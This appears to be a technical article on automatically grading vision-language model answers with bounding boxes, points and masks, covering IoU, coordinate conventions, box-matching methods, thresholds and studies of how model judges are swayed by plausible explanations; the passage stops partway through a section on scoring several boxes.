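# Grading Visual Answers Automatically with Bounding Boxes and Other Checkable Spatial Outputs

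## Why answers about images are hard to grade, and what a box adds

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and produces text. Measuring how often that text is right usually involves thousands of questions, so a program has to do the grading. Many grading programs read only the answer. Another approach is to ask the model for a location as well, most often a bounding box, which is a rectangle, defined by four coordinates, that encloses an object or region. A program can compare two rectangles by arithmetic, without the judgment about meaning that comparing two sentences takes.

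*VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,157 questions that requires models to answer questions about images and mark the pixels that support their answers. For an image with stained-glass windows, four systems correctly answered that the windows are circular. However, all four marked irrelevant regions, and their marks each scored below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

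A grader that reads only the text passes all four systems. It would also pass a fifth system that had marked the windows perfectly, because that system would have given the same answer. Reading the word "circular" more carefully would not help, since the word is correct. The opposite failure occurs with another image from the same benchmark, where the models marked a blue vehicle accurately but answered that it was to the right of a truck when it was ahead of the truck.

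We can't tell from a bad mark what went wrong. Two of the four systems paired a language model with SAM3, a separate tool that turns a phrase into a marked region, so the language model may have picked the windows and SAM3 failed to mark them. Either way, anyone who used the mark to check the answer would look at the wrong part of the picture.

A model can answer a question about an image correctly by accident. *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question "What is the defect on the bottle?", which is easy when the image shows one bottle but ambiguous when it shows several. If the question is about color and a neighboring bottle has the same color as the target, a model that picks the neighbor still answers correctly. Guessing also works some of the time. On the paper's benchmark of crowded scenes, always giving the most common answer for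 each type of attribute scores 34.3%, against 15.8% for random choice. Marking the target in the image instead of describing it in words raised accuracy by about 15.5 points on average, which suggests that finding the right object was a good part of the difficulty.

A model can answer correctly and still give the wrong evidence. In one test condition of *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), models answered 58.7% of questions correctly, but got both the answer and the evidence right on only 9.0%. The 9.0% figure doesn't measure how many answers really came from the image, since a model may see the evidence correctly but draw it poorly. A more direct measurement from the same paper is that 39.3% of correct answers arrived before the model had received the part of the image that the answer required. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a similar result, with benchmark scores that stay stable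 even after the experimenters weaken the visual evidence.

### Three ways to grade

The simplest grader is exact text match, in which a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. It works well when the question forces a short reply, such as the single option letter inside a fixed tag that Mundra and colleagues asked for. A few rules can loosen the comparison. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, accepted numbers within 5% of the stored value, ignored capitalization and punctuation, and allowed either the letter or the text of an option. When no rule settled a case, they passed it to a language model, because exact match fails when a free-form answer has the same meaning as the stored one but different wording.

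That language model is a model judge, meaning a language or vision-language model used to assess whether an output is correct. The judge in VISTAQA gets the question, the stored answer and the tested model's answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. Other judges get the image, the question and the tested model's answer, but no stored answer, and check whether the answer fits the image. This second arrangement, called reference-free judging, is attractive because nobody needs to write correct answers in advance, but the judge is much easier to fool.

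Neither grader would have caught the stained-glass error from the tested system's answer alone. A rule applied to a structured output catches it. *Grounding the Ungroundable* (2026) gives a prompt that requires such an output. The model must return JSON, a text format that programs can parse, containing a one-sentence answer and a list of evidence items. Each item has a label and four coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000. If the model counts objects, it must draw one box per object, and the number of boxes must equal the count. If it reads text, it must box that text. If the object in question does not exist, the model must say so and return an empty list.

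A program can check some of these demands without any annotation. If the answer is four but the model lists five boxes, the output contradicts itself whatever the image shows. Annotated boxes allow more checks. *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering* (2026) scores a model's boxes against the annotation and separately tests whether the marked evidence supports the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. However, a rule checks only what its author thought to include.

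### Boxes, points and masks

A box usually comes as four numbers, x1, y1, x2 and y2, which give two opposite corners. A point is a single pair of coordinates, which can show which object is meant but not how big it is. A mask is the exact set of pixels that belong to an object or region, whereas a box can also include background. For example, a circle fills about 79% of the square that encloses it, so even a perfect box around a circular window contains roughly one-fifth wall.

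Grounding means linking a phrase or an answer to the place in the image or video that it is about. An evidence region is the box, point or mask a model offers to support its answer. The reference region is the annotated box or mask that counts as correct, though the annotation can be wrong. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) reports a re-check of annotations in cases where models seemed to have boxed the wrong object. The annotation was faulty in about a third of the re-checked cases.

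Graders mostly compare an evidence region with a reference region using intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two regions overlap divided by the area they cover together. For example, two boxes of 200 by 200 pixels, one shifted 50 pixels sideways from the other, have an IoU of 0.6.

- Each box covers 200 × 200 = 40,000 pixels.
- The overlap is 150 pixels wide and 200 high, which makes 30,000.
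- Together they cover 40,000 + 40,000 − 30,000 = 50,000, subtracting the overlap once so as not to count it twice.
- IoU = 30,000 / 50,000 = 0.6.

Identical regions have an IoU of 1, and regions that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If two boxes of equal size and width w are offset sideways by d, their IoU is (w − d) / (w + d). IoU therefore falls faster than you might expect. A shift of a quarter of the width lowers it to 0.6, and a shift of a third lowers it to 0.5, a common pass mark. For boxes 100 pixels wide, a 50-pixel shift lowers it to 0.33.

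A low IoU can mean that a box has the wrong extent or that it is on the wrong object. *Jag* (2026), a paper on predicting boxes directly, shows an example of each in comparing its model with a baseline. Asked for the "elephant with trunk up", the baseline boxed only the raised trunk of the correct elephant. Asked for one airplane behind another, the new model boxed a different airplane from the annotated one. Both boxes fail at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The airplane error is more worrying for a grader of answers, because a model can take a color or a count from the wrong object and report it fluently. Wrong-object boxes do tend to cover real objects. In the self-prediction study, 81% of the wrong-object boxes from one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, covered some other annotated object, compared with 34% of its boxes with the wrong extent.

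The task of drawing a box for a phrase predates current models. Linguists and computer scientists had long studied referring expressions, phrases that single out one thing among similar things, but they mainly studied how to produce them. Mundra and colleagues trace the move to real photographs through ReferItGame in 2014 and the RefCOCO datasets in 2016, in which a model reads a phrase and finds the object it describes. In those datasets the location is the whole answer. GQA, which Drew Hudson and Christopher Manning published in 2019, contains compositional questions about everyday scenes. Its images come with boxes around many of the objects, so later researchers could test answers and locations on the same pictures. The most recent work, including VISTAQA, uses the location as evidence for a separate answer in words.

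### Who supplies the box

In question answering, the tested model outputs the box along with its answer in words, and a bad box counts against the model. The reference region comes from people who annotated the image beforehand.

In image and video generation, the tested model produces only pixels, so a separate tool has to extract the boxes. For images this tool is usually a detector, a model that finds objects of named classes and returns their boxes with confidence values. For video it is a tracker, which follows the same object from frame to frame. Nobody can annotate an image before the model makes it, so the rule compares the boxes with the prompt. If the prompt asks for a cup to the left of a plate, the program looks for one box of each kind and compares their horizontal positions. A bad box may be a detector error, and a correct picture fails if the detector misses the cup.

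Some systems mix the two arrangements. In *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026), a model decides whether an image supports a claim and writes a justification. A language model then picks a short phrase from the justification, and Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts free text, returns boxes for that phrase. The boxes are presented as visual evidence for the verdict but don't change it. They show where the detector found a match for the phrase, but not necessarily what the verdict was based on.

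The survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) describes grounding as a way to verify that a model can locate what it talks about. It also cites work that found no causal link between training models to ground and fewer mentions of objects that aren't in the image. So a box is useful only if someone checks it, because asking for one does not by itself make the answer more reliable.

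### What happens when nobody checks the box

Cai and colleagues got discouraging results when they used a benchmark called JUPE to test roughly what happens if that step is skipped and a capable model judge is shown the answer, the explanation and the box and left to decide.

The experiment holds the image, question and candidate answer fixed and varies only the accompanying explanation. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to induce errors, with 96 wrong candidate answers and 84 right ones. Fourteen judges, from small open models to proprietary ones, saw the image but no reference answer and rated each candidate answer from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The answer came either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: a plain justification of 80 to 100 words, the reasoning that had produced the answer, or an argument built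 on one of 41 persuasion techniques. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the explanations.

Without an explanation, the judges rejected only 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. With a plain justification, they rejected 29.7%, a drop of 12.7 points. Deliberately persuasive explanations had no greater effect, lowering the rate by 12.5 points. Adding a plausible explanation also led judges to accept between 36% and 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

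One might suppose that explanations confuse the judges. What the authors found is closer to leniency. They borrow two quantities from signal detection theory, the statistics of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Write W for the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, R for the share of right answers that it rejects, and z for the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

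d′ = z(W) − z(R)  and  c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)].

Discriminability, d′, measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, measures its tendency to reject answers, whether right or wrong. Without an explanation, Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, rejected 40.6% of wrong answers and 20.7% of right ones. With a plain explanation, it rejected 17.7% of wrong answers and 4.8% of right ones. Its criterion fell by 0.77, while its discriminability rose slightly, by 0.16. Across the 14 judges, the criterion fell by 0.39 on average (95% interval 0.29 to 0.50) with no clear change in discriminability, which means the judges accepted more answers but separated right from wrong about as well as before.

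The judges became worse at catching errors, but this hardly shows in their overall accuracy. Because they also stopped rejecting right answers, that figure fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

The effect apparently depends on the text supporting the particular answer. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. The judges' ignorance doesn't fully explain the effect. On 70 easier questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93.2% of the time, persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from about 84% to 77%.

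Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* by changing only the visual details in a correct response and asking judges to compare the two versions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct version in 30.5% of cases. In more than half of those failures, it had correctly answered a direct question about the image, so it had the information but did not use it when judging.

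Two of the 14 judges rejected more wrong answers with a plain explanation than without one: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (67.7% against 61.5%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (38.5% against 28.1%). The causes seem to differ. Gemini's criterion rose by about the same small amount whether the text was a real argument or filler, so the argument's content had little effect. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it saw an explanation written for the answer, or even filler, but not when the explanation came from a different question. Luna still passed well over half of the wrong answers in every one of these conditions.

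The study's most direct test of boxes uses 120 questions built from GQA. Each question has a right candidate answer and a wrong one, which names another object in the same image. Cai and colleagues added a condition in which a red box marked the object that the candidate answer named, and the prompt introduced the box as visual evidence. The table shows the average percentage of wrong answers rejected, along with the percentages for six of the twelve judges.

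| Judge | No explanation | Plain explanation | Plain explanation and red box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 judges | 73.0 | 57.5 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.8 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0 | 70.8 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 81.7 | 65.8 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.0 | 51.7 | 44.2 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 63.3 | 45.0 | 28.3 |

The box made matters worse for nine of the 12 judges, and it barely reduced the share of right answers that judges wrongly rejected, from 4.0% to 3.6%. The box accurately enclosed the object that the wrong answer named, but that had no bearing on whether the object was the right one. The experiment did not include a box without an explanation, so the effect of a box alone is unknown.

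Results for the three strongest proprietary judges barely changed, so someone who can afford to run one could reasonably discount the averages. But it is still hard to know in advance which judges are safe. Luna, which had been resistant on the main set, lost 4.2 points here with a plain explanation.

Better prompting helps a little. One study tested five one-sentence additions to the instructions on ten judges facing persuasive explanations, which had cut the rejection of wrong answers from 40.2% to 24.4%. Telling the judge to be conservative about accepting an answer raised the rate to 30.4%, and telling it to work out its own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Two warnings, that the explanation might bias the judge and that it might be persuasive, each added about one point, and asking for a summary of the explanation made no difference. Results varied a lot by judge. The conservative instruction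 raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers from 25.8% to 48.5%, but also raised its rejection of right answers from 9.8% to 24.8%, while InternVL3.5-8B got slightly worse. Training a judge specifically to notice visual errors helps more. Park and colleagues brought the error rate on their comparison down to 14.3%, from 23.5% for an existing judge model of the same size.

A simple program could have graded the same red boxes by requiring an IoU of at least 0.5 with the right object's box. It would have rejected all 120 wrong candidates, however good the explanation sounded, because the study had excluded any wrong object whose box overlapped the right one at an IoU of 0.2 or more. It would also have passed all 120 right candidates, but only because their boxes were the annotated boxes themselves, and no tested model draws boxes that precisely. The comparison favors the program because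 it is given the right object's location in a reference box, which someone has to draw first, while the judges had to find the object themselves.

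## Choosing which spatial output to ask for

A grader can check only what the prompt asks the model to output. A single point doesn't show whether the model can locate an object's edges, and a single box doesn't show whether it can find other objects of the same kind. Asking for more lets a program check more, but it also requires more annotation and gives the model more ways to fail that are unrelated to visual perception.

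### The shape of the region

Box coordinates are easier to grade than a picture the model has drawn on. *Show Me the Answer* (2026), a paper on locating answers in dashboards, explains that an image generator may redraw elements, change labels or colors, or regenerate the whole dashboard, in which case the returned picture no longer shows the original evidence. Box coordinates leave the image unchanged, and a program can compute IoU from them directly.

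A box shows where an object is and how far it extends, but an annotator has to draw a rectangle for each object, and the model has to get four numbers right. In *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability* (2026), a study built on puzzle games, GPT and Gemini models recognized objects well but drew boxes that overlapped poorly with the reference boxes, and they rounded their coordinates to multiples of ten. On a scale from 0 to 1000, this rounding would move an edge by at most 5 units. Shifting a square box 100 units wide by 5 units sideways and 5 units down leaves an IoU of 0.82, so rounding can't explain bad boxes around large objects. For a box 20 units wide, the same shift leaves an IoU of 0.39, which fails at a threshold of 0.5.

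A point is easier to produce. The program only checks whether it falls inside the reference region, so old annotations can be reused. *PointRL* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned existing boxes, masks and labels into 1,647 pointing exercises. Large objects are easy to hit by luck, though, since an object that fills 30% of the image catches 30% of random points. A reference box can also accept points that miss the object, such as a point on the wall in the corner of a box around a circular window. With some models, a point is the only option. UI-Tars, one of the models in the puzzle-game study, returned single points even when prompted to draw a rectangle by dragging the mouse.

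Asking for a mask lets a grader detect when a region spills onto a neighboring object. But annotators need a long time to trace outlines, and vision-language models generally can't write masks as text. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) produced masks by giving SAM3 phrases chosen by a vision-language model. If the tested system works this way, a bad mask may be due to an error by SAM3, as with the stained-glass windows. Masks are more useful as reference answers than as the output to ask for. Zhang and colleagues turned each mask into a box, and also into a point by taking the interior position farthest from the edge. A benchmark with reference masks can therefore change its output format later without new annotation, but masks can't be recovered from boxes or points.

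They had both versions of every location, so they could compare boxes with points directly. They trained copies of Gemma3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, on written reasoning in which a tag gives the location of each important object. The images, questions, answers and reasoning were the same for every copy, and only the contents of the tags differed. They then used reinforcement learning, either with or without a reward for accurate locations. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct, averaged over four runs.

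| Benchmark | Boxes | Points | Boxes, location reward | Points, location reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TallyBench (counting) | 37.24 | 39.03 | 38.81 | 39.31 |
| CountQA (counting) | 10.73 | 12.34 | 11.19 | 11.65 |
| VSR (spatial relations) | 66.82 | 65.38 | 68.08 | 64.67 |
| EmbSpatial (spatial relations) | 57.62 | 60.25 | 59.93 | 60.88 |
| SpatialMQA (spatial relations) | 37.64 | 39.13 | 38.68 | 39.01 |
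| MultihopSpatial (spatial relations) | 34.89 | 37.03 | 37.68 | 37.01 |

Points did better than boxes on both counting benchmarks. On the four spatial benchmarks, boxes and points scored about the same with the location reward, averaging 51.1% and 50.4%. Zhang and colleagues think points did better at counting because the task requires a model to tell objects apart but not to determine their sizes. Marking a point is also easier than drawing a tight box, which should matter most when objects are small, partly hidden or irregular. For spatial relations, a box adds information about size and edges, but many questions only require the model to find the right objects.

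The explanation is plausible, though the experiment doesn't test it directly. The advantage of points in counting was also small, at 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points without the location reward and about half a percentage point with it, which could be noise. These numbers measure how much each format helped one small model answer, so they don't show which format makes grading more accurate. Still, if a question only asks how many objects there are, there is little reason to require boxes.

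### Marked candidates or written coordinates

A grader can avoid coordinates by drawing several candidate boxes on the image, asking the model which one contains the target, and checking the answer by exact match. However, someone has to supply the candidates, the marks change the image, and guessing succeeds more often than it does with coordinates.

Mundra and colleagues tested six open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on MIMO-Bench, their benchmark of crowded scenes. The models found the target in 52.9% to 59.3% of cases when they chose among four marked boxes, compared with 25% for random choice. Their success rate fell to between 8.3% and 25.1% when they gave coordinates for an unmarked image, where chance is about 9%.

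The coordinate test set no minimum IoU. A written box counted as correct if the annotated object it overlapped most was the target. In effect, the model was choosing among all the annotated objects in the image, typically about 14, instead of among four. Mundra and colleagues attribute much of the gap to this difference. The models scored 2.1 to 2.4 times chance with marked boxes and 0.9 to 2.8 times chance with coordinates.

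A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, estimates how much the number of options matters. If a model is w times as likely to pick the target as any other single object, it picks the target out of four objects with probability w / (w + 3), and out of 14 with probability w / (w + 13).

- Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.3% with four options, which gives w ≈ 4.4 and predicts 25% with 14 options. It actually scored 25.1% with coordinates, so the extra options could explain the whole gap.
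- Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 53.8% with four options, which predicts 21% with 14. It actually scored 8.3%. The extra options would explain about 33 of the 45.5 points between its two scores, leaving about 13 for other causes.

The split is approximate because the calculation assumes a model is equally likely to pick any of the wrong objects, which is unlikely in a real scene. But it suggests that the same low score can have different causes in different models.

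Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B did no better than chance when asked for coordinates, yet both picked the right marked box more than half the time. They could often recognize the target when choosing among marked boxes, but they couldn't turn its position into numbers. In a crowded image, a slightly displaced box lands on a neighbor, and Mundra and colleagues also counted a reply without a usable location as a failure. When InternVL3-14B had to give both coordinates and an answer, it located the target in only 10.7% of cases but answered 55.9% of the questions correctly. Some of those correct answers may come from guesses or similar neighbors, but the 10.7% is still not a reliable measure of how often the model found the target.

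Some small models can write coordinates accurately. *LOCUS* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B, without extra training for the task, reached an IoU of at least 0.5 on 90.6% of a sample from RefCOCO, and at least 0.9 on 61.9%. These scores may overstate the model's ability, because its earlier training included RefCOCO data. Even so, if a model from this family scores 25% in a crowded scene, it has more likely chosen the wrong object than written the wrong coordinates for the right one.

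### One region or every instance

Asking for one region requires little annotation and is enough to catch a model that reads a color off the wrong car. Asking for every instance also exposes missing, extra and duplicate regions. Su and colleagues match predicted points to targets one to one, so five points on the same bird count as one hit and four errors.

The drawback is that annotators have to find everything, and they don't always agree on what there is to find. In *HG-Bench*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had two people independently box the answers on 50 samples of handwritten homework. The mean IoU was 0.86, but only 85% of the boxes had a counterpart at an IoU threshold of 0.5. A model that drew the same boxes as one annotator would therefore lose marks when graded against the other's boxes.

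Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduced this work in *Answer with Evidence* by starting from images that already had boxes. Their dataset, RoadSceneVQA-G, has 34,736 questions about pictures from roadside traffic cameras, with 4,677 in the test set. GPT-5 drafted questions and answers, and annotators corrected them and selected the boxes that support each answer. Two reviewers then checked every item and required each numeric answer to equal the number of boxes. For example, "How many cars are waiting at the intersection?" has the answer 3 and three boxes. The number of boxes per question ranges from zero, as for a question about the weather, to 55.

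Two more people re-annotated 5,000 items without seeing the original labels. After settling their disagreements, they confirmed 98.6% of the answers and 97.8% of the box sets. A model judge found no errors in a sample of the same size, but that result is weaker evidence. When Guan and colleagues deliberately gave two judges evidence boxes from other scenes, the better judge noticed only 51.1% of the swaps.

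Some questions can be answered without a complete list of boxes. "Is there any pedestrian crossing the street?" has seven reference boxes in RoadSceneVQA-G, although one pedestrian is enough to justify a yes. Suppose a model answers yes and boxes one pedestrian perfectly. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 1, and its recall, the share of reference boxes that it found, is 1/7. Its F1, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.25. Guan and colleagues' joint score requires an F1 of at least 0.5, so this output fails. The prompt should therefore specify whether to box one example or all of them.

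It should also say what to do when there is nothing to mark. An empty list is the correct output for the weather question, but Su and colleagues' parser rejects empty lists as invalid because all their exercises have a target. Partly hidden objects also need a rule. *BOP-Refer* (2026), a benchmark for locating objects in 2D and 3D, tells models to box the whole object, including any hidden parts. A model that boxes only the visible half would score an IoU of about 0.5 even though it identified the right object.

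### Coordinate formats

Many models write coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000, where 500 means halfway across the image whatever its size in pixels. Others use pixels, and the order of the numbers varies too. The prompts in *BOP-Refer* follow these conventions:

| Model family | Scale | Order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Pixels | Not specified in the main instruction |
| Claude | Pixels | x first |
| Gemini and Gemma | 0 to 1000 | y first |
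| Qwen | 0 to 1000 | x first |

Reading coordinates in the wrong order can ruin a score without producing an error message. Suppose Gemini correctly boxes an object as [200, 700, 300, 800], with y first. A grader that reads x first places the box on the other side of the image, where its IoU with the object is 0. The usual validity checks still pass because every number is between 0 and 1000 and the corners are in the right order.

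Pixel coordinates can be wrong because companies may shrink an image before the model sees it. *GUI-Primitives* (2026), a test of pointing at items on screens, reports that Anthropic limited images to 1,568 pixels and OpenAI to about 1,024 on the long side, without telling the user. If a screenshot 3,136 pixels wide shrinks to 1,568, the model's answer for a button at pixel 2,000 will be pixel 1,000. *GUI-Primitives* avoids this by shrinking each image to a known size first and then scaling the coordinates back. Coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000 also avoid the problem, as long as shrinking keeps the image's proportions.

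Recent models do well on *PointerBench* (2026), which tests fine-grained pointing on screens, but its results also show how badly a format can distort a comparison. Claude Fable 5 led with an average of 83.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 81.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 77.7%. The older GPT-5 scored 23.0%. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.2%, but the benchmark used Gemini's raw outputs without converting their coordinates. Zhao and colleagues, who first used a few examples to work out each model's axis order, found that Gemini 3.0 Pro was among the best of the models they hadn't trained themselves. The near-zero scores are therefore probably due to the missing conversion and aren't evidence that Gemini can't point.

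Current models almost always produce coordinates that a program can read. *Getting to the Point* (2026), a study of pointing as an aid to counting, found coordinates outside the image in fewer than 0.21% of cases. On the homework pages of HG-Bench, most of the large commercial models returned readable output almost every time when allowed one retry, but they were less reliable at putting the boxes in the right place.

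| Model | Readable output (%) | F1 for answer boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 100.0 | 50.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, February | 49.4 | 52.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, April | 99.8 | 55.2 |

Zhao and colleagues asked every model for coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000. *BOP-Refer* uses a different convention for GPT and Claude, which may explain some of the gap between those two and Gemini. The two versions of ByteDance's Doubao look almost equal on F1 because the calculation leaves out unreadable outputs, which the February version produced on half the samples. On a combined score that counts those failures as zero, the February version got 21.2 and the April version got 42.7.

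Running a few images with one large, obvious object near a corner before grading anything else immediately reveals swapped axes and wrong scales. In a crowded scene, these errors look like poor visual perception by the model.

### Regions before or after the answer

A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it. If it writes "three cars are waiting" and then lists boxes, it generates the number before marking any cars. Guan and colleagues found that models trained this way often contradict themselves, for example by stating one car and boxing two.

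They measure this with say-point consistency, which is how often the number stated in an answer equals the number of boxes. The calculation skips answers that don't state a number, so the sample can be small. Qwen3.5-27B scored 82.3% without fine-tuning, but on only 277 answers.

Write I for the image, q for the question, a for the answer and B for the set of boxes. The two orders correspond to two ways of splitting the same probability:

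Answer first: p(a, B | I, q) = p(a | I, q) × p(B | I, q, a)

Boxes first: p(a, B | I, q) = p(B | I, q) × p(a | I, q, B)

Both equations are always true, so the model can be consistent in either order. In the first line, the model has only the image and the question when it writes the number. If it then always lists the correct number of boxes, it contradicts itself exactly as often as its initial count was wrong. In the second line, the model also has B when it writes the number, so it can count its own list. Guan and colleagues call this second order Enumerate-then-Answer.

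The test was to fine-tune Qwen3-VL-8B twice with the same data and training budget, changing only whether the answer came first. Say-point consistency rose from 26.6% to 93.7%, and box F1 rose from 52.2% to 73.0%. A later reinforcement learning stage raised them to 97.9% and 75.6%. Two simpler ways of getting agreement, both applied to the answer-first model, show what the training added.

| Version | Number matches boxes | Precision | Recall | F1 | Answer and boxes both right |
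|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer first | 26.6 | 83.8 | 37.9 | 52.2 | 46.3 |
| Same model, stated number replaced by the box count | 99.9 | 83.8 | 37.9 | 52.2 | 40.2 |
| Same model, prompted to list boxes first | 2.9 | 9.6 | 78.6 | 17.1 | 12.4 |
| Trained to list boxes first | 93.7 | 82.6 | 65.4 | 73.0 | 51.2 |

Replacing each stated number with the box count makes the two agree almost perfectly without changing any boxes. It also makes the answers worse. The share of stated numbers that were right fell from 42.7% to 14.1%, because the model's original numbers were more accurate than its box counts. Prompting the model to list boxes first, without retraining it, produced more than 57,000 wrong boxes and 6,114 correct ones. Anyone who can't retrain a model should test the boxes-first order on it before relying on this result.

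Training the model to list boxes first improved the boxes, mainly because it found more of the objects. But say-point consistency, the agreement between what the model says and what it boxes, doesn't measure whether the list is complete. If there are eight cars and the model boxes five and writes "five", its consistency is perfect. The trained model still missed about a third of the reference boxes overall, and its recall fell to 34.8% on questions with seven or more objects. The dataset's reference answers reach only about 92% on say-point consistency, because approximate quantity words fail the exact rule, so a model can score higher than the references while missing many of the objects.

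Listing boxes first doesn't necessarily improve the count. On CARPK, a benchmark of crowded parking lots, the boxes-first model was off by an average of 2.51 cars per image, compared with 2.48 for a version trained to give only the number. The boxes made the count checkable with almost no loss of accuracy, but someone still had to compare them with reference boxes to find the missing cars.

The order also affects how well we can find errors by comparing the model's answer with its list, a check that needs no annotation. A model that answers first makes roughly two attempts at the count, so a mismatch shows that at least one is wrong. If the model instead takes its answer from its own list, any object missing from the list is also missing from the count, and the check can't detect the omission.

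## Scoring a location against a reference

A program usually takes six steps to grade the n boxes a model returns against the m reference boxes.

1. Parse the output. If it contains no readable list, the item scores 0.
2. Convert the coordinates to pixels in the original image.
3. Check for empty lists. If n and m are both 0, the item scores 1. If only one of them is 0, it scores 0.
4. Compute the IoU of every returned box with every reference box.
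5. Pair returned boxes with reference boxes, using each box at most once.
6. Count the pairs whose IoU reaches a threshold, or average the IoU values.

Empty lists need their own rule because the formulas below would otherwise divide by zero. They can be common. *CoHD* (2025), a paper on finding objects from descriptions, uses a dataset in which 32,202 of 278,232 phrases (11.6%) describe nothing in the image. A model that always returned an empty list would get full marks on those phrases, so it makes sense to report their scores separately.

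If TP is the number of pairs whose IoU reaches the threshold, then

precision = TP / n

recall = TP / m

F1 = 2 × TP / (n + m)

The method used to pair the model's boxes with the reference boxes can change TP. For example, suppose two parked cars partly overlap in an image, and all boxes are 100 pixels wide and equally high. The reference boxes start at pixels 0 and 45, and the model's boxes start at 25 and 70. A greedy program takes the pair with the highest IoU first, so it matches the model's first box with the second car (0.67). The model's second box is left with the first car, at an IoU of 0.18, so F1 at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.5. The other pairing gives two IoUs of 0.60 and an F1 of 1. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the largest total IoU, which here is the second one (1.20 against 0.84). The choice of method matters mainly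 in crowded scenes, where one box can overlap several references.

Testing a point is simpler. A point (x, y) hits a box if x1 ≤ x ≤ x2 and y1 ≤ y ≤ y2, and it hits a mask if the pixel at (x, y) belongs to the mask. If there are several points, the program can pair them with references in the same way, replacing IoU with 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.

### Thresholds and small objects

Counting the pairs above an IoU threshold can rank two models differently from averaging IoU over all pairs. Suppose one model always finds the right object but draws loose boxes, each with an IoU of 0.6. Another draws almost perfect boxes (0.95) on 65% of items and boxes the wrong object on the rest. The second model looks slightly better on average IoU, with 0.62 against 0.60. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the first scores 100% and the second 65%. The first model is more useful for checking answers because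 its boxes always show the right object.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, report accuracy at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and the mean over nine thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. A model that draws loose boxes around the right objects does well at 0.5 and badly at 0.9, while a model that picks the wrong objects loses points at every threshold.

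A fixed threshold is much harsher on small objects. Rearranging the shift formula, IoU = (w − d) / (w + d), gives the largest sideways shift d that still passes a threshold t for a box of width w:

d = w × (1 − t) / (1 + t)

| Width of square box (pixels) | IoU after a 10-pixel shift | Largest shift at t = 0.5 | Largest shift at t = 0.75 | Largest shift at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
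| 50 | 0.67 | 16.7 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 33.3 | 14.3 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 66.7 | 28.6 | 10.5 |

The same 10-pixel error fails a 20-pixel box at the most lenient threshold and passes a 200-pixel box at the strictest.

Human annotators show the same effect. In *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset of children working together, two annotators boxed the same video frames. Their boxes had a mean IoU of 0.89 on children's faces but only 0.66 on left hands and 0.69 on right hands. Hands also move more and have less obvious edges, so size isn't the whole explanation.

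Little of this problem shows up in RefCOCO because its objects are fairly large. Chen and colleagues measured size as the square root of area and found that RefCOCO's objects range from 105 to 607 pixels. Their benchmark, Ref-L4, includes objects as small as 30 pixels, and they report separate scores for objects below 128 pixels, from 128 to 256, and above 256. Splitting the results by size takes little extra work and shows whether a low average comes from small objects.

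An average IoU also needs a human baseline. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had five volunteers do a sample of the tasks in *BEAR*, a benchmark of skills that robots need. The volunteers averaged IoUs of only 0.77 to 0.83 on the three kinds of box task, though they succeeded on 92% to 95.5% of the pointing tasks. InternVL3-8B, a small open model, averaged 0.37 on boxes around ordinary objects. That is a poor result, but it should be compared with the volunteers' 0.83 rather than with a perfect score of 1.

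### Scoring several boxes

When an answer needs several boxes, one tempting rule is to take each reference box, find the returned box that overlaps it most, and average those IoUs:

Best-overlap score = (1 / m) × the sum, over all reference boxes, of the highest IoU with any returned box

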